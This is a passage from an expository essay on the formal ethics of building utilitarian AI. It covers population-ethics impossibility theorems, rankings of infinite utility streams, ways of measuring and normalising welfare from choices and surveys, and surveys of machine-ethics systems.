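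Critical-level utilitarianism leads to the sadistic conclusion too. With a critical level of 2, adding one person at −5 changes the score by −7, and adding ten people at 1 changes it by −10, so adding the miserable life ranks higher. A milder repugnant conclusion also follows, since a thousand people at 2.1 score 100 and rank above the ten at 10, who score 80. With a critical level of 8, lives in the larger population would have to be much better for it to rank higher, but one person at 8, who scores 0, would rank above a million people at 7.9, who score −100,000. Blackorby and colleagues still recommend a critical level above zero, because they find the original repugnant conclusion unacceptable.

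If we accept separability, extended to populations of different sizes, the critical level has to be constant. Suppose that adding someone at level *c* to just one population *v* makes it neither better nor worse. Let *u* be any other population. By separability, *u*, *v* and the newcomer together are exactly as good as *u* and *v* together. Separability also lets us remove *v* from both sides, so adding the newcomer to *u* alone makes it neither better nor worse. The average view violates this extended separability, because adding someone at 5 improves a population averaging 4 but worsens one averaging 6.

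### Where zero lies

Moving the zero of everyone's utility scale doesn't change how outcomes rank by total utility when the population is fixed, but it can when the number of people varies. If we subtract 1 from every utility in the table, the ten people total 90 and the thousand total 0, so the total view now ranks the ten above the thousand. A program that compares populations therefore needs a specified score for a neutral life on its welfare scale.

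Blackorby and colleagues propose fixing two points on each person's scale, 0 for a neutral life and 1 for an excellent one. If the gaps on each person's scale are meaningful, these two points make all the numbers comparable between people. But the method assumes that one person's excellent life is exactly as good as another's, which is a moral and factual judgement that needs defending.

Income is a particularly poor substitute for welfare when the population can change. Blackorby and colleagues studied income rankings that would agree with a welfare ranking whatever prices people faced. Such a ranking can't change when all incomes shrink in the same proportion. If adding someone is ever an improvement, it must remain one when everyone's income shrinks until the added person can barely survive. The ranking must therefore either never count adding a person as an improvement or sometimes count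 adding a life not worth living as one.

### An impossibility theorem

A better formula might seem to be the answer, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that limit what any formula can do. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out one of the simplest, which has four conditions:

- **Quality:** some population of equally excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
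- **Dominance addition:** raising everyone's welfare and also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take a well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If we add enough people at the bottom level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and each is better off than everyone in the other.

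No complete and transitive ranking meets all four. Four populations show why:

| | Population | Total | Average | Critical level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Q | 10 people at 11 and 90 at 1 | 200 | 2 | −100 |
| R | 100 people at 2 | 200 | 2 | −100 |
| S | 100 people at 3 | 300 | 3 | 0 |

Let P be the excellent population that the quality condition guarantees, and suppose that lives at 3 or below are barely worth living. Dominance addition makes Q at least as good as P. Inequality aversion makes R at least as good as Q (with more than 90 extra people if 90 are too few). Egalitarian dominance makes S better than R. S is therefore better than P by transitivity, but the quality condition requires P to be at least as good as S.

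The total view violates the quality condition. The average view and the view with a critical level of 3 violate dominance addition, since their scores fall from P to Q.

A defender of the total view may be happy to reject the quality condition, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaced it with something harder to reject. The total view also implies what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population includes people in agony. Ten people at −100 and 1,101 people at 1 have a total of 101, which beats P. The stronger theorem keeps egalitarian dominance and adds four conditions:

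- **Non-extreme priority:** for some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is worth a slight loss to one other person.
- **Non-elitism:** lowering one person's welfare slightly is worth it if this raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
- **Weak non-sadism:** for some number of bad lives, adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
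- **Weak quality addition:** whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The total view fails the last condition. With a critical level of 2, the formula fails weak non-sadism, because adding enough people at welfare level 1 lowers the score by more than adding any given number of bad lives. Leximin fails non-extreme priority if the one other person is the worst off.

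Arrow's theorem stops applying once we can compare welfare between people, but Arrhenius's theorem would hold even if we had every fact about people's welfare.

### Ways to respond

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the repugnant conclusion. Accepting it keeps the formula simple, but anyone who does so because they hold the total view must also accept the very repugnant conclusion.

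More complex formulas can avoid the best-known bad conclusions, but they introduce new ones. Sakamoto constructs a family of formulas that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion and satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and a weak form of the Pigou-Dalton condition. One member adds *T*/(1 + |*T*|), where *T* is total welfare, to the geometric mean of everyone's utility. The geometric mean is set to zero if anyone's utility is zero or below. The ten people at 10 then score 10.99, and the thousand at 1 score about 2. But a trillion people at 10 plus one person at 0 score about 1, less than the 1.5 for a single person at 1. Sakamoto regards this fragility as unacceptable.

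Another reply targets the assumption that we can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps. According to *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* (2021), all of Arrhenius's theorems depend on it. If we reject it, we can say that excellent lives always outweigh any number of mediocre ones without having to name a slight loss of quality that no gain in numbers could make up for. But the paper also has an impossibility result about prospects that doesn't need this assumption.

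Eckersley recommends giving up completeness, at least for high-stakes systems. Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must be left open. If only P and S were unranked, the other three comparisons would still imply that S is better. Broome's proposal that the neutral level is vague is one way to meet this requirement. In a simple version, the critical level could be anything from 0 to 3, and one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in that range. P is then unranked against both Q and S, while the other two comparisons hold. The 2011 theorem never assumed completeness, so this response to it also requires weakening some conditions from "at least as good as" to "not worse than".

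A system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a quarter or more. Learning the objective from human judgements doesn't avoid the problem if the result is a complete ranking.

When a system can't rank its options, Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing seems especially doubtful here, because it also affects who will be born.

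Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" may not be transitive. If so, we could keep all four comparisons, but a standard sorting routine might rank the same populations differently depending on the order in which it received them. Arrhenius replies that the theorems can be rebuilt as claims about what we ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The rebuilt theorems lead to a situation in which every available act is wrong.

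All of this may be irrelevant to a particular decision. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* raises the possibility that, given the facts about the climate, all the rival theories favour the same policy. A designer can test this by running several formulas on the real options, and would need to choose a formula only if the results differed.

### Endless time and discounting

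If there will always be another generation, an outcome is an endless list (*u₁*, *u₂*, *u₃*, …) of each generation's welfare. Outcomes then often can't be ranked by their sums. For example, if every generation has welfare 1 in one outcome and 2 in another, both sums are infinite, although everyone is better off in the second.

Discounting makes the total finite, as long as utilities stay within fixed limits. It multiplies the utility of generation *t* by δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning uses the same method. If we discount yearly with δ = 0.97, welfare a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as welfare today. With δ = 0.99, it counts for more than a third as much.

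Economists have two reasons for discounting. The first is that if future people are richer, an extra pound will do less for them, which is a reason to discount money. The second, pure time preference, discounts welfare itself, so that the same pain matters less merely because it happens later. Sidgwick rejected pure time preference, and the economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that the pure rate can plausibly be zero. It adds that the usual adjustment for wealth is valid only for very small changes in a person's wealth, and that most long-term policies involve larger ones. A programmer who picks a discount factor of δ = 0.97 just to get a finite total is also deciding how much future people count.

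Other rules compare endless streams without a fixed discount. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, lists three:

- **Overtaking:** *x* is better than *y* if, from some point on, the running total of *x* stays ahead by at least some fixed amount.
- **Long-run average:** *x* is better if its lead per generation eventually stays above some fixed positive amount.
- **Patient limit:** *x* is better if its discounted total is higher for every δ close enough to 1.

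| Comparison | Overtaking | Long-run average | Patient limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …) | first | first | first |
| (5, 0, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, 0, …) | first | neither | first |
| (1, 0, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 0, …) | neither | neither | first |
| (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) | neither | neither | first |

Benefiting a finite number of generations doesn't change the long-run average, so that rule violates strong Pareto. Zame presents all three rules as treating generations equally, but the third row shows that the patient limit, as defined here, favours the earlier generation, because δ is always greater than δ².

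### Pareto against equal treatment

Full anonymity contradicts strong Pareto when the stream of generations is infinite. Suppose the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is changed by raising the second generation to 1. Strong Pareto makes the new stream better. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and full anonymity makes them equally good. Economists therefore usually require only finite anonymity, which applies to rearrangements of finitely many generations.

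Even this is too much for a numerical score. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no welfare function that assigns a real number to every endless stream satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The argument needs only utilities of 0 and 1:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1, and assign one to each generation. For any real number *r* between 0 and 1, let *L(r)* be the stream in which generations with fractions below *r* get 1 and the rest get 0. Let *H(r)* be the same stream with one more generation raised to 1.
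2. By Pareto, *H(r)* scores higher than *L(r)*, so there is a gap between their scores.
3. Take a larger number *s*. *L(s)* raises infinitely many generations that were at 0 in *L(r)*, and *H(r)* raises only one. By anonymity it doesn't matter which one, so we can suppose that *L(s)* raises it too. Then *L(s)* scores higher than *H(r)*, and the gap for *s* lies entirely above the gap for *r*.
4. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore needs its own separate gap on the number line. Each gap contains a fraction, but there are far fewer fractions than real numbers, so this is impossible.

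*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extended the result by proving that no numerical welfare function preserves the overtaking ranking.

A ranking doesn't have to come from a score, as leximin shows. In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete, transitive rankings satisfying both conditions exist. He began with the comparisons that the two conditions force, then extended them to all pairs of streams. The extension relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets us pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without specifying a rule.

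Zame showed that this reliance is unavoidable, even if we require only weak Pareto. If a formula of set theory defines a complete ranking, nobody can prove from the standard axioms that the ranking meets both conditions. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar result by a different route for streams of zeros and ones. Any ranking that treats generations equally and counts a gain for infinitely many of them as an improvement is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly.

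Greinecker and Nielsen proved that some of these complete rankings put almost every pair of streams in a strict order. Their proof, in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, refutes Zame's claim that any such ranking must treat almost all pairs as equally good. They found that the mistake doesn't affect Zame's other theorems.

### What a program can still do

Together, these theorems show that we can't write a program and prove that it ranks every pair of endless streams transitively while respecting Pareto and treating generations equally. A faster computer wouldn't help, because nobody can specify the ranking. But the theorems depend on requiring the ranking to include every possible stream and to compare all of them.

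If there is a last generation, the ordinary sum satisfies both conditions, but the horizon is difficult to choose. Suppose a project lowers the first generation's welfare by 10 units and raises every later generation's by 1. The project lowers the total if the horizon is 10 generations and raises it if the horizon is 12. If people live beyond the horizon, their welfare gets zero weight, which is a heavier discount than δ = 0.97 would give them.

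A program can also handle infinite streams if it accepts only those with a simple description. For streams that eventually repeat, it can compare long-run averages and, if these tie, average the difference between the streams' running totals. It then ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the first stream's lead alternates between 1 and 0 and so averages a half. This rule ranks every pair of such streams and satisfies strong Pareto, and rearranging finitely many generations does not change its rankings.

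For streams in general, a program can use an incomplete ranking. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, replace anonymity with the requirement that rearranging two outcomes in the same way doesn't change how they compare. They prove that a utilitarian ranking satisfies this requirement, strong Pareto and a further independence condition, and that it contains every comparison in any other ranking that satisfies all three.

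A construction in Lauwers's paper shows why completeness is a problem. One explicit rule ranks *x* at least as good as *y* if *x*'s running total is at least as high as *y*'s at all but finitely many horizons. This rule satisfies both conditions, but it can't rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), because the first is ahead at every odd horizon and the second at every even one. We could settle this case by counting only the odd horizons. Settling every case this way would require a decision about every possible set of horizons, with all the decisions consistent, and no explicit rule can be proved to do that.

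## How can a machine be told what welfare is?

Every formula so far starts from numbers like client one's 9 under rota A, and none of the theorems covers how to obtain them. A machine has sensor readings, records of people's choices and their answers to questions. Someone has to decide how to turn these into a measure of how well a life is going.

### Three accounts of welfare

In 1984 Parfit distinguished three kinds of account of welfare: hedonism, preference theories and objective lists. Each requires different data. Hedonism counts only how a life feels, so a machine applying it would need a record of each person's feelings over time, with intensities on a single scale so that it could weigh an hour of boredom against a minute of pain. Psychologists get closest to this by prompting people at random moments to report how they feel. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism that most of us would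 refuse to spend our lives plugged into a machine that supplied pleasant illusions, so we seem to care about more than feelings.

Preference theories attract engineers because choices are easy to record, but a designer has to decide which preferences count. In one of Parfit's examples, we meet an ill stranger, hope that they recover, and never hear of them again. If the stranger recovers, our preference is satisfied, but our lives don't seem to go any better.

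Objective-list theorists name things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as health, friendship and knowledge. To apply such a theory, a machine needs the list, a measure of each item and a way to weigh the items against each other. The United Nations' Human Development Index has a similar structure. It turns life expectancy, schooling and income per head into scores between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean. This approach doesn't require asking people what they want, but someone has to defend the choice of items and the formula that combines them.

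### Finding preferences in a physical world

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to define preferences without starting from a list of people. Harsanyi's agents stand outside the world, and their utility functions are given. Real people consist of the same matter as everything else, so a complete definition has to pick out which pieces of matter have preferences and what those preferences are. The definition has six steps:

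1. **The world** is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that each have one of finitely many states, with a rule that turns the state of all the cells at one time step into their state at the next. A history *h* is the whole sequence of states.
2. **The possible agents** are patterns. Any finite set of cells, at any time step, forms a pattern *s*, whether it makes up a brain or a patch of empty space.
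3. **The possible preferences** are utility functions. Each one, *u*, assigns a number to every possible history.
4. **Bayes' theorem**, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the probability that *u* is the pattern's utility function: *P(u | s)* = *P(s | u)* × *P(u)* / *P(s)*.
5. **The pattern's welfare** is the average of *u(h)* over all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities.
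6. **The total** adds up the welfare of every pattern at every time step.

The fourth step needs some interpretation, because nothing in a pattern of cells specifies its goal. Oesterheld treats *u* as the goal of an imaginary designer who chose the pattern. *P(s | u)* is the probability that an approximately rational designer would have put *s* there in order to maximise *u*. It is high if the pattern is unusually good at bringing about histories that score well on *u*. It is low if many other patterns would do equally well, because the probability is spread across all of them. Entropy, for instance, increases almost everywhere, so the fact that a pattern increases it is little evidence that this is the pattern's goal.

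*P(u)* is the prior, the plausibility of *u* before anyone looks at the pattern. To see how much depends on it, suppose a pattern might want to stay intact, want to spread, or want nothing. A designer with each of these goals would have picked the pattern with probability 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively.

| Goal | First prior | Result | Second prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay intact | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
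| Spread | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Given the same pattern, a machine using the first prior would mostly protect it, while one using the second would mostly help it to spread. Oesterheld suggests Ray Solomonoff's prior, which makes a utility function more probable the shorter the program that computes it. This penalises contrived goals, such as a falling stone's supposed desire for exactly what happens to it.

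The prior also affects how much each agent counts. The functions *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences and explain the pattern equally well, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other. But 2*u* has twice the influence on the total. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem of comparing utilities between individuals but sets it aside, while noting that utilities between 0 and 1 would allow normalisation.

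Including every pattern avoids having to define life or consciousness. Oesterheld expects a rock to get nearly all its probability on constant functions, which give every history the same number and so represent not caring what happens. But the constant still needs a value. If a person takes the rock's place, the total gains the person's welfare and loses the rock's constant, so the constant works much like a critical level for adding people. Patterns also overlap. A person's body minus any one cell is itself a pattern, so the sum may count a large body more often than a small one.

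Nobody can run this calculation, because no program can compute Solomonoff's prior and the sums cover infinitely many functions and possibly infinitely many patterns and times. The total may diverge or depend on the order of addition. Applying the definition to our universe would also require a description of every particle and, for *P(s | u)*, an agreed theory of rational choice. Oesterheld claims only to have taken a first step towards giving ethics a formal basis, and warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The achievement is an explicit definition that doesn't begin with a list of agents, although it leaves the most contested choices to its probability distributions.

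### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, started from agents whose insides we can read. A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward at each step and keeps an estimate, *V*, of the total future reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Its happiness at a step is

reward + γ × (*V* after the step) − (*V* before the step).

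Engineers call this quantity the temporal-difference error and use it to correct the agent's estimates. Suppose an agent expects 10, receives a reward of 2, and then learns something that cuts its estimate to 5. With γ = 0.9, its happiness is 2 + 4.5 − 10 = −3.5. In Daswani and Leike's example, an airline passenger enjoys a free drink just as the crew announce that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive reward, but the bad news outweighs it.

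Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness avoids a problem with the simpler option of equating happiness with reward. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change which actions are best, but under the simpler definition it would make the agent much happier. Under theirs, the added constant cancels once the agent has adjusted its estimates. Multiplying every reward by 10 still multiplies happiness by 10. Only the sign of an agent's happiness is therefore meaningful, so a utilitarian can't add up the happiness of different agents. Daswani and Leike list comparability between agents among their aims, but accept that their definition doesn't achieve it.

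Daswani and Leike tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings. Adding up recent rewards did slightly better, at 0.59, as did a model by the researchers who ran the game, at 0.60, though it had three weights fitted to human data. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive because expected rewards in the game were close to zero, which makes reward and surprise hard to tell apart.

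Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness is an odd one for a welfarist to maximise, because an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, however good that world is. An agent whose estimates stay fixed below anything that could happen is happy at every step, though it wouldn't act sensibly. Oesterheld's definition doesn't reward low expectations, because it depends on whether the world goes as the agent prefers. Daswani and Leike's is far easier to compute, but only for software that stores a value estimate, and nobody can read such a number from a care client.

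### Utilities from choices

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can't adequately describe their values in rules, so machines should learn them statistically. The usual data are choices between two options. People don't always choose the same way, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this inconsistency to measure how strong their preferences are:

*P*(choosing *x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(*u(x)* − *u(y)*)))

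If the utilities are equal, the probability is one half. As the gap grows, it approaches 1. The number β measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β rises they make fewer and fewer errors. Rearranging the formula gives

log(*P*(*x* over *y*) / *P*(*y* over *x*)) = β × (*u(x)* − *u(y)*).

The data can reveal only the left side. On the right, utilities appear only as a difference, so adding 100 to all of someone's utilities changes none of their choices. That difference appears only multiplied by β, so doubling the utilities and halving β changes no choices either. As *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) explains, researchers therefore fix the amount of noise, often at 1, instead of estimating it along with the utilities.

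Losing the constant doesn't matter for a utilitarian sum over a fixed population, but it does for the other formulas and for comparisons between populations of different sizes. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, argues more generally that choice models can determine choice probabilities, but that levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare usually depend on the analyst's convention.

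The lost scale affects the sum as well. Clients one and two would each gain 3 units from moving from rota B to rota A, and client three would lose 4. If all three choose with β = 1, the first two pick A over B 95% of the time and client three picks B 98% of the time. A machine that assumes β = 1 recovers these differences correctly, and A has the higher total by 2. Suppose instead that clients one and two fill in the form in a hurry, so their β is ½ and they pick A only 82% of the time. The machine, still assuming β = 1, infers a gain of only 1.5 for each of them. Their total gain of 3 is now less than client three's loss of 4, so the machine chooses B. The two clients have lost influence because they hurried, although nobody's welfare has changed. People who are confused or using an unfamiliar language could lose influence in the same way.

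Adding up learned utilities therefore assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Theoretical work on training language models often makes this assumption explicitly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give every user the same β, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives all annotators the same noise scale.

Some researchers instead estimate how noisy each person is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does so for paid workers who compare items, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets noise depend on facts about the person. The first method works because all the workers judge the same underlying rewards, so anyone whose answers are closer to random must be less reliable. When people's interests differ, near-random answers could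 equally come from someone who hardly cares. A utilitarian wants to give little weight to a weak preference but full weight to a strong one expressed carelessly, and Bradley-Terry data can't distinguish the two.

Noise can also vary within one person. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models people who attend closely to some comparisons and barely to others. If people behave this way, no single β describes even one client.

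Economists can also remove the scale by including prices. If a shopper's choices are noisy, their response to price shrinks in the same proportion as their response to everything else, so the ratio between the two doesn't depend on β. Gao shows that in a standard model of this kind, both the constant and the scale cancel out of changes in welfare measured in money. But adding up money treats a pound as worth the same to everyone, and a rich client will usually pay more than a poor one to avoid the same discomfort.

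### Putting everyone on one scale

Normalisation, a more common fix, rescales each person's utilities so that some statistic, such as the range or variance, is the same for everyone. Since β multiplies all of a person's utility differences, it also multiplies the range and the standard deviation, and dividing by either removes it. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, therefore still ranks A first when two of the clients hurry.

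Sen pointed out in 1970 that the 0-to-1 rule isn't the only symmetrical one. We could just as well set everyone's worst option to 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalising variance, the average squared distance from a person's mean utility. They write mainly about someone undecided between moral theories, but regard comparing people as a formally analogous problem. Equalising variance can give a different result from equalising range. Suppose Ann likes nine of ten possible rotas and hates one, while Bob likes five and dislikes five. Each liked rota scores 1 and each disliked rota scores 0, so both ranges are 1. If Bob likes the rota Ann hates, replacing it with one that only Ann likes leaves the total unchanged. The standard deviation,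 which is the square root of the variance, is 0.3 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob. After dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, Ann gains 3.3 from the replacement and Bob loses 2, so the total rises. Variance normalisation gives Ann's objection more weight because she likes all the other rotas, whereas range normalisation does not.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that variance normalisation best captures the idea of giving everyone an "equal say". They formalise that idea in two ways, and derive variance normalisation from reasonable-looking axioms under both. The rival methods they consider, including range normalisation, have such a derivation under at most one. The argument supports variance over range for anyone who wants people to have equal influence, but it gives a utilitarian no reason to want equal influence, because all these methods ignore how much each person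 has at stake.

Like range normalisation, variance normalisation over only the available options is sensitive to irrelevant ones. It ranks A first, but adding rota D = (0, 0, 3) puts B first, with totals of 1.63 for B, 1.09 for C, 0.56 for A and −3.29 for D. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that such methods can recommend *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x* in three separate choices. They prefer to normalise once, over all the sets of options someone might face, weighted by how likely each set is. This removes the cycles but requires utilities for an enormous range of options, and defensible probabilities for them.

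*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by a collaborator on this work, concedes that the search for a principled normalisation failed "in a certain sense", and notes that every non-dictatorial normalisation that respects the Pareto principle is vulnerable to lying. A client who learns that the service rescales everyone's answers can gain influence by misreporting their own.

### Separating values from mistakes

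All these methods assume that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases and errors. The planner turns the values into behaviour, which is all an observer sees.

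For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose client three always picks rota A. The client might value A and choose well, value B and always choose the worse option, or value neither and pick A out of habit. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A mistake about the reward function could be serious. Whatever policy a machine follows, it loses at least half as much value as the worst possible mistake would under some reward function consistent with the behaviour.

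Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a theory, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person values nothing, and their planner simply produces this behaviour.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
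- The person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always fails.

Reversing both the values and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives an explanation that fits equally well and is almost the same length. The Bradley-Terry model has the same symmetry, since changing the signs of β and every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Assuming that β is positive is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about values or rationality that no observation can establish. Oesterheld similarly assumes that an approximately rational designer chooses each pattern.

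The argument that a sensible explanation must be longer than the absurd ones is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Their reason is that a sensible explanation has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, a bias that seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Critics reply that a complicated explanation could still be the shortest one that produces complicated behaviour. They add that a parallel argument would show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, which few physicists would accept. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, and a machine that confused a person's values with their opposite would be much worse than one that learned nothing.

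*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) is more optimistic. People regularly predict what near-strangers would value, even about outcomes that neither has considered, because a person's values are connected. For example, someone who wants an end usually wants the means to it. A machine with a model of this structure could infer many values from a few. This seems right, but the inference still relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann called for.

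*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much each standard model of behaviour leaves undetermined about a person's values, and how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred values go wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of what is left undetermined to agents that discount the near future especially steeply, as humans seem to.

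### Surveys and health measures

Governments mostly ask people directly about their welfare. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, multiplies years of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. In the common EQ-5D questionnaire, patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and analysts look up the weight for that combination of answers.

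The weights come from surveys, usually of the general public. In a time trade-off, someone who thinks ten years in a given health state is as good as seven in full health gives that state a weight of 0.7. A standard gamble instead uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, with full health and death as the two possible outcomes, so its weights also reflect people's attitudes to risk. The two methods often give different weights for the same state.

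QALYs fix two points on everyone's scale, as Blackorby and colleagues propose for whole lives. This supplies the constant and the unit that choice data lack, but it assumes that a year of full health is equally good for everybody. QALYs also omit anything the questionnaire doesn't cover, so a care visit that relieves loneliness without changing any of the five answers adds no QALYs.

Life-satisfaction surveys measure welfare more broadly, by asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. Since 2021 the British Treasury has allowed officials to count a one-point rise for one person for one year as a unit of benefit, worth about £13,000 at 2019 prices. Adding these points assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, and that people with equally good lives give the same answer.

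### Adaptive preferences

Another objection to both surveys and choices is that people adjust their wants to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who have lived with severe deprivation may report being content because they have stopped hoping for more. Suppose that years of poor service lead client three to rate rotas A, B and C at 5, 6 and 5.5, instead of 1, 5 and 3. Nash welfare was highest for B, but the client's low expectations make it highest for A, the rota on which the client originally scored lowest. The totals are now 405 for A, 308 for C and 216 for B.

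Under Daswani and Leike's definition, this adaptation happens automatically once expectations catch up. They note that most studies of lottery winners, accident victims and others whose lives changed sharply found that people drifted back towards their earlier level of happiness, as the definition predicts. A machine that maximised happiness in this sense would have little reason to prevent a permanent injury, because the injured person would be unhappy only until they had learned what to expect.

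However, adaptation doesn't always distort people's ratings of their lives. People with a disability often rate their lives higher than the public imagines, and they may know more about what those lives are like. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. Over ten years, switching from the public's weight to the patients' lowers the value of a cure from 4 QALYs to 2, and raises the value of saving the life of someone who will still have the condition from 6 to 8. Using patients' ratings therefore strengthens the case for keeping them alive but weakens the case for curing them.

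Preference theorists often reply that the only preferences that count are informed ones, or ones a person would have formed with better options. Nobody can record such preferences, so a machine would have to predict them from a theory of how deprivation shapes what people want. The care service could instead check facts such as falls, missed meals and days without company, and treat a bad record as evidence of low welfare even if the client reports being content. It would then use an objective list to judge the welfare of the clients whose own answers it trusts least. It would also need a way to distinguish clients who have given up from those who are happy living alone.

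## How has utilitarianism been written into planners and robots?

A program that has numbers for people's welfare can add them up and choose the option with the highest total. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, first presented in 1991, Gips suggested that a robot could score situations by adding up each person's happiness. Slavkovik (2022), in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, finds this early interest in utilitarianism unsurprising, because the theory turns a moral decision into maximising a quantity. In the hand-written systems built since then, the welfare numbers have come from users, from programmers, or from sensors and crash statistics.

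Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines act morally. In its best-known survey, deontology, which is based on duties or rules, appears more often than consequentialism, although writers on the field often say that consequentialism dominates. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 machines. It classifies 15 entries as purely deontological and 9 as purely consequentialist. Including hybrids, 24 entries use deontology and 20 use consequentialism. Nearly all the consequentialist machines apply utilitarianism to single acts, not to rules.

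*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless cites this survey when it calls consequentialism dominant. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a later survey with some of the same authors, calls consequentialism "a popular, if not the most popular, choice". The totals also depend on who classifies the work. In 2018 Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a small humanoid robot to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid harming people. Tolmeijer and colleagues list that work as consequentialist, while Zhong and colleagues list it as rule-based.

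### Jeremy and the Utilibot

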